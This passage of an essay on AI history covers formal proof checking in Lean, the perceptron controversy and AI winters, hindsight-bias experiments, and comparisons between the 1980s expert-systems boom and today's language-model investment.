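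A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. A model translating a flawed argument may repair or replace a step so that the checker accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, where they found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. The theorem can still be true, but the written proof may not correctly explain why.

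The kernel can have bugs too. AI agents have been very good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on such flaws in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which lets users recheck a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent, and the original kernel checked that proof. For an error to go unnoticed, every kernel would have to miss it, which is much less likely than a bug in one.

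### Does this vindicate symbolic AI?

Lean manipulates explicit symbols by exact rules, and *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* counts it among symbolic methods. It also relies on a large store of hand-written knowledge. Its mathematical library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean resembles Cyc in this respect but has been far more useful to its field. The approach suits mathematics because definitions are exact and theorems have no exceptions, whereas Cyc had to handle everyday rules with exceptions, such as actors in costume.

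But Lean did not come from expert systems. Hales traces its foundations to type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 to avoid paradoxes about sets. Earlier proof checkers, such as Automath, Mizar and Isabelle, led up to it. None of this work involved interviewing specialists or assigning certainty factors. Proof checkers share one idea with MYCIN and XCON, which is to keep a small general engine separate from a large body of knowledge. But logicians had separated axioms from rules of inference long before computers existed.

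Symbolic AI's founders also hoped that programs would find proofs, not just check them. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist, which Simon presented at the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, searched for proofs in elementary logic. Neural networks now do much of that search, and symbolic programs verify the results. This counts as a defeat for anyone who expected written rules to produce the ideas.

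Neural networks now write much of the text of formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's models produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Machine-written proofs are often wordy, so the number of lines exaggerates the difference. Still, language models have largely removed formal mathematics' version of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Proofs in symbolic form were worth having, but for decades the work of writing them by hand kept most mathematicians away.

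That makes the result more encouraging for some expert systems than for others. Where the rules are exact, an expert system can act as the checker. AT&T's PROSE could already test an equipment order that a person had worked out, and it could presumably test one from a language model. Medicine has no equivalent, because even specialists disagreed about the right treatment in MYCIN's evaluation. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose a different combination, in which a language model reads the patient's notes and enters the findings, and DXplain ranks the diseases. Their preliminary work suggests that a model can read the notes reliably. DXplain could then remind a doctor of a disease the model had missed, but it couldn't prove the model wrong.

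## How much AI research existed before deep learning

DXplain and the earliest proof checkers were in use decades before deep learning became dominant, and defenders of earlier AI often say that much of the field already existed by then. Records from the time help show how many people were interested in AI, which ideas they had, and which ideas worked.

### Members, conferences and books

Enthusiasts founded SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's interest group for AI, in 1966. Its membership roughly doubled in the four years to 1973, when it reached 1,241, and then rose to 3,500 by mid-1978, Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year up to 1973 and 23 per cent a year afterward, during what many accounts call the first AI winter. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

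SIGART may have grown because there were more young computer scientists, not because AI was becoming more attractive to them. According to Haigh, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science around 1970 and 15,121 ten years later. That sixfold increase is close to SIGART's over a similar period. Many members may have done no research themselves, but the group clearly didn't shrink.

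Conference attendance comes closer to a count of active researchers.

| Year | Conference or society | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | International Joint Conference on AI | nearly 1,000 |
| 1980 | First AAAI conference | about 800 |
| 1986 | AAAI conference | about 5,100 |
| 1987 | First International Conference on Neural Networks | 1,500 |
| 1987 | First NeurIPS conference, also on neural networks | about 750 |
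| 1989 | International Neural Network Society (members) | 3,500 |
| 2011 | Six large AI conferences together | about 7,300 |
| 2018 | The same six | 27,396 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS (expected) | 13,500 |

The 1977 figure is from Haigh. The two AAAI figures are from Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *AAAI-86*, and from *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*. The 1980s neural network figures are from Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) gives the 2018 total and the growth since 2011, from which the 2011 total follows. The last figure is from Stanford HAI's *The AI Index Report 2019* (2019).

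Haigh writes that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after a peak in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s. The fall probably overstates the loss of researchers. AAAI had 110 commercial exhibitors in 1986, and vendors and their customers had little reason to come after the expert-system industry collapsed. Later totals overstate the number of researchers, because by the early 2010s about a dozen specialist conferences had replaced the two general ones, and a researcher who went to three is counted three times. Our World in Data also warns, in *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), that online attendance makes recent years hard to compare with earlier ones.

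Even allowing generously for these problems, most of the growth in numbers came after deep learning. NeurIPS roughly doubled in its first 25 years, then grew about ninefold between 2012 and 2019.

Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually described as a golden age for the field, then rose steadily through the 1970s and jumped in the 1980s. "Expert systems" was just as common at its peak in the late 1980s. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its own peak, and its use was still declining.

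This measures how much people wrote about AI, so a book attacking the field counts as much as one praising it. It also tracks how often the field's name appeared, not how much research was done. According to Stanford HAI, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers more than quadrupled between 1998 and 2018, although use of the phrase in books declined for the first twelve of those years.

Conference and membership figures also depend on what was called AI. In his 2023 talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh observed that whether a project was called AI had more to do with who did it and who paid for it than with its technical content. In the late 1980s, for example, neural-network researchers had a new society of their own, which reached 3,500 members in about two years, whereas SIGART had taken twelve years to reach that size. In a 1990 survey cited by Olazaran, only 17.8 per cent of neural-network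 researchers came from computer science, compared with 34.2 per cent from electrical engineering. A count of only the members of AI societies would have missed many of the people whose methods now dominate the field.

Most of these records are also American or in English. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, found that Korean publications on the subject grew through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the field was shrinking in the United States. The count includes anything with the keywords "brain" or "neuro", so it must have picked up some medical work. Shin's history of the researchers is better evidence. Several computer scientists returned from the United States in 1985, founded an AI association and began working on programs to read handwritten Korean. Many Korean characters look alike, and older methods could not tell them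 apart, so some researchers turned to neural networks. In 1994 Korea hosted a new international conference on neural networks, with 300 papers from 20 countries. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* cautions that Korean AI did not always flourish. Still, the AI winter that followed the expert-system boom was evidently not worldwide.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh rejects the idea of an AI winter in the 1970s and thinks it comes more from online summaries than from scholarship. But Senator, writing in 2026, dates a first winter from the mid-1970s through 1980, and says it happened because programs based on logic could not handle the richness of real problems. Senator gives no figures for funding or membership. Some historians have used the same period, and Shin attributes the dates 1974 to 1980 to scholars such as Garvey.

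The term "AI winter" is probably newer than the 1970s, though later writers seem to have applied it to that period. When Drew McDermott warned of a coming collapse in 1984, he mentioned that some people were calling it the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter scientists were then debating.

Accounts of the AI winter of the 1970s usually begin with the Lighthill Report of 1973. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it from the mathematician James Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported research on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but opposed funding for attempts to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory caused funding to fall in other countries.

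In the United States, the cuts had more to do with the Vietnam War. Many in Congress thought the military had too much power over university research. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance, and a 1973 law applied a similar restriction to ARPA, the agency later called DARPA. The change most affected the leading laboratories, which were used to large grants with few conditions. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the money for a well-known robot project ran out, and Peter Hart, one of its researchers, moved to expert systems.

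Total spending on AI could have fallen sharply even while SIGART grew. Olazaran reports an estimate that DARPA provided about 75 per cent of American funding for AI between 1964 and 1974. If DARPA had cut its AI budget by a third and nobody had replaced the money, total funding would have dropped by a quarter. Year-by-year totals for all funders would show whether funding fell, but neither Haigh nor Senator provides them.

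If an AI winter means a drop in both funding and interest, the 1970s don't qualify, because interest grew. It would be more accurate to call the period a funding squeeze at a few famous laboratories. Haigh suggests that histories emphasize the squeeze because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Accounts of the disappointment do predate the web, though. By 1986 the founders of the Korean association were already warning their colleagues that American enthusiasm had turned to severe criticism in the 1970s.

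### The perceptron controversy

Neural network research fared much worse, and its decline began in the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. It trained only one layer of weights, which limits what a network can learn.

Suppose a card company treats a payment as suspicious if the card is abroad and the customer's phone is at home, or the other way round. Let *c* be 1 if the card is abroad and *m* be 1 if the phone is abroad. A single unit flags the payment if

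uc + vm + b > 0,

where training sets the numbers u, v and b. To get every case right, the unit has to satisfy four conditions:

| Card | Phone | Suspicious? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | No | b ≤ 0 |
| Abroad | Home | Yes | u + b > 0 |
| Home | Abroad | Yes | v + b > 0 |
| Abroad | Abroad | No | u + v + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the conditions for the suspicious payments gives u + v + 2b > 0, and adding those for the innocent ones gives u + v + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so training can't find weights that work. An expert system could handle the problem with two short rules.

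A network with a middle layer can handle it too. One middle unit responds if at least one of the two is abroad, another responds if both are, and the output unit flags the payment if only the first responds. But researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train middle units, because a mistake in the output doesn't show which unit was responsible.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind for machines with one trained layer. Many AI researchers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing, but Olazaran shows that Minsky and Papert had no proof about networks with several layers, only an "intuitive judgement" that they would disappoint. David Block, an ally of Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final design.

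The research also stopped for reasons other than the book. Two of the main groups, at SRI and under Bernard Widrow at Stanford, had already given up on neural networks. Rosenblatt was still working on them, and was filling a laboratory room with the parts of Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. But DARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt's grants, once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, had almost run out by the time he died in 1971. A colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of funding.

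Accounts of the role of Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* changed as neural networks came back into favour. In 1981 Minsky said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had put a stop to them. By 1988 Papert was pointing out that more than half of the book described what perceptrons *could* do, and complaining that the AI field had used it as a proof against all neural networks. In a 1996 article, Olazaran concludes that symbolic AI's rise as an institution produced the official version of the debate, and that people rewrote it after neural networks revived.

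Olazaran takes an approach from the sociology of science, in which scientists settle which side is technically superior by ending their dispute, so technical superiority can't explain why the dispute ended. That seems too strong in this case, because nobody could train the middle layers well, which was a good reason to doubt that perceptrons would soon be useful. Olazaran also interviewed most of the participants in late 1989, when neural networks were fashionable and people on both sides had reputations to defend. But the narrower conclusion, that nothing proved by 1969 justified giving up on networks with several layers, holds up.

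### From an idea to a working system

The method that eventually trained those networks is backpropagation. It works backward from the error in the output and gives each middle unit a share of the blame, according to how much that unit affected the result. Suppose a fraudulent payment gets a score of 0.18 when it should get 1, an error of 0.82. One middle unit had an output of 0.5, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of 2. Its share of the error is

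0.82 × 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.41.

The last two factors measure how sensitive the unit's own output is to its inputs. The program can now correct the middle unit with the ordinary rule for a single unit, using 0.41 as the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on each input equal to 1 rises by 0.041. If there are more layers, the program repeats the calculation for each.

Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s, but met resistance to applying it to neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their version in *Nature* in 1986, and interest grew quickly. The work didn't require new hardware or large datasets, so researchers' resistance probably delayed the idea by about a decade.

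The delay between the idea and powerful systems had other causes. Bell Labs began its work on handwritten digits in the mid-1980s and designed special chips for neural networks. After field trials, NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Getting from backpropagation to a product that recognised the ten digits therefore took about ten years, and the designers needed other techniques as well to make it work. A digit-reading network that Bell Labs researchers described in 1998 had about 60,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 60 million in AlexNet in 2012.

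Some people at DARPA suspected early on that large neural networks would do well on large problems, even though small ones had achieved little on small problems. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, described this belief in 1988, calling it a gamble and admitting that the theory was not good enough to support it. A study for the agency proposed spending $390 million over eight years, and DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. The belief turned out to be right, but no one could have confirmed it with the computers of 1988.

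Other areas of AI had similar delays, as Haigh's history of the period shows:

| Idea | Early work | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech from statistics | IBM, 1970s | Dictation on home computers by the late 1990s, Apple's Siri in 2011 |
| Robots that react directly to their surroundings instead of planning in a detailed model | Rodney Brooks at MIT, by 1991 | Millions of robot vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s |
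| Networks that learn to recognise features in images | Yann LeCun and colleagues, 1980s | Cheque readers from 1996, general image recognition after 2012 |

Much of what people now call AI therefore existed as an idea by 1990, but there were far fewer working systems, and each did one narrow job. The people who had an idea were often not the ones who made it work, and a claim that AI "already existed" can easily credit the first group with what the second achieved. It is also a mistake to treat everything before 2012 as failure, since banks were by then using neural networks to read cheques.

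### What textbooks left out

Students in the 1980s would have learned little of this. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook also left them out, but gave a reason. It said that of the many attempts to build learning programs from random networks, "none of them have met with any degree of success".

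That was a defensible summary of the results so far, but it didn't show students that the main obstacle was a training problem someone might solve. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that textbook authors regularly make such omissions. He said that after a major change in a science, they rewrite its past as steady progress toward the current view and drop whatever doesn't fit. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester, helped to interview the head of the university's AI group, who described neural networks as the most recent of AI's few successes. Haigh was startled to reread this decades later, having learned by then that neural networks were as old as the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, had one chapter out of 27 on neural networks.

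Symbolic AI now gets some of the same treatment. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has said that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start, but as Haigh points out, the methods that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. Senator says there is little awareness in the AI community of earlier booms, but cites no survey. The 16 charts of AI history described earlier all omit the Semantic Web, which is firmer evidence, though it concerns only one branch of symbolic work.

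Symbolic AI is omitted less completely now than neural networks were in the 1980s. Russell and Norvig's fourth edition, from 2020, still has chapters on logic, planning and knowledge representation, so its readers will learn far more about symbolic AI than Winston's readers learned about neural networks.

In *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp describe AI as a web of research threads that combine, fade and sometimes return, and reject the usual story of steady breakthroughs. They map these threads with "phylo-epistemic networks", diagrams that link research communities, concepts and technical inventions. According to VUB (2026), the Brussels university where Steels is an emeritus professor, the book argues that abandoned ideas may be useful for later research and that the current concentration on generative AI puts the field's variety at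 risk.

Steels and van Trijp also have a stake in this history. Van Trijp has presented a case study tracing language research at the Sony laboratory in Paris, where he works, and at Steels's former laboratory in Brussels. Garvey notes that insiders have written much of AI's history. Some have been frank about this, including Newell (1983), a founder of symbolic AI, who warned readers of his history that he was "not just a participant but a partisan".

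The revival of neural networks is the best example of an abandoned idea that proved valuable, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In the 1990s some people ranked artificial life with symbolic AI and neural networks as a main approach to AI, but it faded as a discipline, as cybernetics had before it. Expert systems could still contain ideas worth recovering, but their past popularity and later neglect don't show that they do. Someone would have to identify those ideas and show what they add to current methods.

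## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of earlier AI

Anyone who judges expert systems today knows that the industry selling them collapsed and that neural networks later succeeded, which investors and programmers in 1985 did not know. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists have studied this bias in experiments since the 1970s, and their results give some idea of how much it might affect opinions of earlier AI.

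### A war in Nepal

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the best-known experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some facts favoured each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

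One group of 20 students read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a final sentence saying how the war ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, only one of which was true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

| Ending | Average probability, no ending given | Average probability, told this ending |
|---|---|---|
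| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. For all 24 endings, the people who believed the ending had happened gave it a higher average probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

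The endings also changed which facts seemed important. On a scale of one to seven, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 on average, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People may judge facts about expert systems in the same way. Someone thinking of the collapse sees XCON's many problem reports in 1980 as an early sign of failure, while someone thinking of the savings sees them as normal problems for a new system.

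Part of the rise could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence too. Suppose someone draws four balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the next ball is blue seems to be 50 per cent. If it is blue, the estimate for the following draw should go up a little, to 57 per cent if every mix was equally likely at the start. Similarly, a student told that the British won may learn something about colonial wars.

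Fischhoff's second experiment dealt with this by telling people to answer as if they had not known the ending. They still rated the stated ending 9.2 percentage points more likely, on average, than the group that saw no ending. The effect varied, and for the British victory it almost vanished (29.8 per cent against 29.4). People did no better when asked to guess the answers of other students who had not seen an ending.

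### Misremembered predictions

People can also misremember their own predictions. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested this using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities as well as they could. After that, the students said which events they thought had happened.

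About three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, 57 per cent remembered lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance. The groups were small, at 23 to 41 people each, and many of the original students missed the second session.

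According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, someone who had given an event a 20 per cent chance would typically remember giving it about 61 per cent if they thought it had happened, and about 20 per cent if they thought it had not.

Hindsight is a reason for caution about the industry veterans' memories. Brad Allen was speaking more than thirty years later when he told the Computer History Museum meeting that Inference's early income had been an illusion. His remark is good evidence of what he thinks now, but it can't show how illusory the income seemed in 1985.

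### How large the bias is

Psychologists often measure the bias with a number called *d*. It is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If *d* is 1, about 84 per cent of the people who don't know the outcome give it a lower probability than the average person who does, compared with half if *d* is zero.

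Two reviews that pooled the published experiments found a modest hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17 (a *d* of about 0.35). Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given conflicting results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues from 2021. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant difference in Brazil, but a small effect when all its comparisons were pooled. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description closely matches the Brazilian study's, so the two may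 share the same data.

| Evidence | Size (*d*) | People without the outcome who fall below the average person with it |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 122 studies | about 0.35 | 63% |
| Guilbault and colleagues, 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues, 890 people | 0.60 | 73% |
| Seda and colleagues, 431 people | 0.12 | 55% |

The bias therefore seems real on average, but smaller and less dependable than the original experiments suggest. Guilbault and colleagues also found that it was weaker for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that it might change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people, depending on the task.

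Applying any of this to the history of AI is inference, because nobody seems to have measured how much the collapse changed people's opinion of how likely it had been. Researchers could give students an unlabelled description of the industry in 1985, tell different groups that it had boomed, levelled off or collapsed, and compare how likely each group thought a collapse had been. Without such a study, we can reasonably suspect that the collapse looks more inevitable now than it should, but we can't put a number on the error or dismiss a particular critic as biased, and those who say that expert systems were bound to fail may be right.

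### Selective memory and famous cases

Hindsight bias affects how likely an event seems, while selective memory affects whether anyone thinks of it at all. The historian R. H. Tawney, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Someone who remembered old forecasts perfectly could still know nothing about 1980s AI except XCON and the bankrupt makers of Lisp machines.

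People forget cases like DARN, a prototype that Xerox built to diagnose faults in a computer disk unit. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that problems with this unit were taking up 30 to 50 per cent of the repair group's resources. After three months, work on the program was interrupted for another three. By the time the interruption ended, Xerox had replaced the disk unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board, so the prototype was no longer worth finishing. Because the project neither succeeded nor failed, it is a poor example for critics or defenders of expert systems, but a fair count of expert-system projects would have to include it.

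A related mistake is to judge a whole method by its best-known cases. XCON probably paid for itself, but most companies did not have DEC's problem or its maintenance staff. The cancellation of Northwest's SeatAdvisor does not show that expert systems could not price airline seats. Gill's survey is more useful than either case because it began with a catalogue from 1987, before anyone knew which systems would last.

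Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not get smaller effects on average. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, concludes that warning people about the bias makes no discernible difference, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For expert systems, reconstructing those perspectives means reading what people wrote before the collapse, including the people who turned out to be wrong.

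### What a panel expected in 1984

Drew McDermott of Yale gave the most famous warning at the AAAI conference in 1984, in a panel discussion transcribed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In his worst case, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse within five years because its vehicles failed to move. Japan would get out of computing, every start-up would fail, large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest, and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI.

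Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the scenario was happening "just as described". The general direction was right, and DARPA did give up on its vehicle. But five years after the panel, expert-system tool vendors' income was still growing, most of the leading firms were still in business, and Texas Instruments had not yet given up Lisp machines. McDermott had said that the scenario was not "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it". He was warning about a risk rather than making a forecast, and retellings make the match with later events look closer than it was.

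The other panellists disagreed with each other about what would happen.

| Speaker | Expectation in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Schank, Yale | Disappointed company presidents might turn senior defence officials against AI | DARPA did shift its money, but after disappointments in its own projects and budget cuts |
| Ron Ohlander, DARPA | A shakeout among machine makers and expert-system companies, with steady or rising government funding | Right about the shakeout, wrong about the funding |
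| B. Chandrasekaran, Ohio State | Perhaps an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble | Too mild |
| John McDermott, Carnegie Mellon | Disappointed customers would become better informed, not turn away | Mostly wrong |

Schank was the most worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to fill them, and some members had done little more than read a book on the subject. Schank thought the companies would blame AI when these groups produced less than expected. A 2021 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* makes the warning firmer and adds Marvin Minsky, saying that he and Schank told the business community that disappointment "would certainly follow". Minsky was not one of the panellists, and although Schank joked about having told a former student that doomsday was coming, the main argument was about what might happen.

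John McDermott, who had written XCON, said customers might be disappointed because they expected programs to do too much, to be easy to build, to succeed every time or never to make mistakes. McDermott could not see why any of these disappointments would make people give up on AI, as long as a reasonable share of projects were useful. Ohlander, who had spent about three years at a naval electronics command, made a similar point. Practically every computing project Ohlander looked at there had run into trouble, but the government kept buying computers because the successes mattered enough.

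This was a sensible argument, and it would have looked wise if expert systems had followed the same path as databases. Its weak point came up in the discussion afterwards, when someone in the audience asked for operational expert systems from the past five years other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history", and said they could see none. John McDermott named three from other organisations, but did not know how much anyone used them or what they saved. Four or five more were in use at DEC.

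An investor who heard that exchange had good reason to be careful. But John McDermott also correctly predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years. The survey of operational systems described earlier found 440, nearly all of them in papers from 1986 or later. The shortage of working systems was the best evidence against the industry in 1984. That evidence soon became much weaker, but the industry still collapsed.

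### What the experts knew in 1986

By 1986 people in the field had described most of the problems that later histories blame. Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox complained of unrealistic expectations, of people using "expert system" as a buzzword to get funding, and of vendors who sometimes exaggerated what their tools could do. They also warned that some projects ended abruptly once the excitement of a prototype wore off and somebody worked out the cost of maintaining it.

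They gave strict advice on choosing a project. A suitable task would take an expert an hour or two. A task that took minutes was probably not worth automating, and one that took much longer than two hours probably needed too much knowledge. The task should not depend heavily on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". Experts had to be available for much of their working time, and a large system would need tens of person-years. They pointed out that the rules and inference engine made up only about 30 per cent of Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells, while the user interface made up 42 per cent.

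A reader could have concluded that the market was much smaller than the vendors hoped, but Bobrow and colleagues did not conclude that it would collapse. They thought expert systems could be built for the right problems and might eventually become a medium for distributing human knowledge. Senator reads the same article as a sign that AI researchers felt they were in short enough supply to choose among sponsors, an attitude that probably put some sponsors off. The article supports both readings. Its list of conditions looked like practical advice in 1986, but someone who knows what came next can more easily read it as arrogance or prophecy.

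The market reports of the time were much worse guides, since even the lowest forecast for 1990 was about five times too high. In 1988 Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Penny Nii published *The Rise of the Expert Company*. Some of this optimism may have been self-interested, because Feigenbaum had a stake in the industry and market researchers sell more reports about a growing market. But the people who bought shares in the shell vendor AICorp in June 1990 were risking their own money, so the end of the industry can't have been obvious to them.

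On this evidence, careful people could have foreseen a shakeout, and Ohlander did. They could also have seen that maintenance would be expensive and that skilled staff were scarce. Nobody on the panel or at Xerox predicted that the slump would last two decades, and it is hard to find anything in the documents of 1984 to 1986 that would have allowed them to.

### When hindsight flatters

Knowing how things turned out can also make earlier work look better. XCON is now the standard example of a successful expert system, but it was nearly cancelled three times, a history that Bobrow and colleagues already found hard to believe in 1986. People at DEC had expected an "instant expert", and the prototype kept making mistakes. If DEC's managers had cancelled it, the same program might now be a standard example of a research prototype that could not be made to work in a factory.

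Hindsight also makes the people who supported neural networks in the late 1980s look far-sighted, but DARPA's deputy director of research called the agency's belief in large networks a gamble. The outcome of a gamble or an investment doesn't by itself show whether it was a sensible one.

Later accounts may have exaggerated the success of PROSPECTOR, an expert system for judging whether a site was likely to contain ore. The program made the reputation of Peter Hart of SRI. Senator lists it among the successes that started the boom and says that it "was used to identify deposits of valuable metals". The claim usually goes back to a 1982 paper in *Science*, which was about a single molybdenum deposit. Senator's wording suggests that the program identified several deposits and was routinely used for this purpose.

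Calling the deposit valuable also takes more evidence than saying it was found. A deposit is worth money only if someone can mine it at a profit, which depends on the price of molybdenum and the cost of digging as well as the geology. To credit the program with a discovery, one would want to know what geologists at the site already suspected, and how many other sites the program had rated highly where drilling found nothing. The story could exaggerate the program's achievement even if the program reasoned well about ore. The people telling the story also had something to gain, since Hart and Richard Duda, a colleague from SRI, founded an expert-systems company in 1983.

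### The 1980s as a guide to the present

The collapse of the 1980s is now a popular guide to what might happen to large language models. Senator proposes that a boom can end in one of three ways:

- Disillusionment: expectations prove unrealistic, investment and research money dry up, and people avoid the name.
- Realism: the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and it becomes one component among others.
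- Explosion: the expectations were justified, and the technology transforms the world.

Senator classifies expert systems as a case of disillusionment and the internet as a case of explosion. For language models, Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but says an explosion is "not inconceivable".

These endings overlap more than the list implies. The internet went through a stock-market crash before it transformed anything, and Senator acknowledges its "growing pains". After the disillusionment with expert systems, rule engines settled into roughly the modest role that Senator calls realism. A crash therefore shows how investors fared but doesn't settle what becomes of the technology.

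The expert systems boom resembled the current one in several ways. Haigh describes a 1984 conference that was starting to feel like a trade show, government money spurred by fear of a foreign rival, and a job market in which a few months of AI experience were enough for a well-paid post. Someone working in AI in 2026 would recognise all of this, as well as the belief that scaling up would solve the remaining problems. The Strategic Computing Initiative assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and Chandrasekaran complained at the 1984 panel about people who thought the answer was to run 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames.

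That last parallel shows that a resemblance between expert systems and neural networks proves little. The belief in scale was wrong for expert systems. XCON, for instance, became harder to maintain as it grew. But much the same belief turned out to be right for neural networks, so a sceptic who had learned from expert systems that scale does not work would have been badly wrong about AlexNet and what followed it.

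AI also attracts far more money now than it did in the 1980s. Senator compares about $1 billion of commercial investment in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024. Prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the later figure is still more than 80 times the earlier one after adjusting for inflation, though the two estimates may not cover the same things. Senator also notes that specialised hardware, which then came from small firms, now comes from some of the world's best-funded companies.

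Investment reflects only what people hope for, so revenue is a better test. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. American vendors of expert-system tools together took in an estimated $105 million in 1989, or roughly $280 million in today's money. OpenAI alone now earns more than 150 times as much, after adjusting for inflation. Expert-system vendors never found enough customers beyond large firms and defence contractors, and language models can't have the same problem.

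Large sales don't rule out a crash. According to the same report, OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months, and a company can have many customers and still have spent more than it will ever earn back from them. Senator also cites a finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. This sounds like the 1980s, but the same paper reports that 78 per cent of organisations were using AI for at least one purpose, so AI can evidently be widely used even when most pilots fail. If investors do lose their money, the result could look more like the internet in 2001 than expert systems in 1990.

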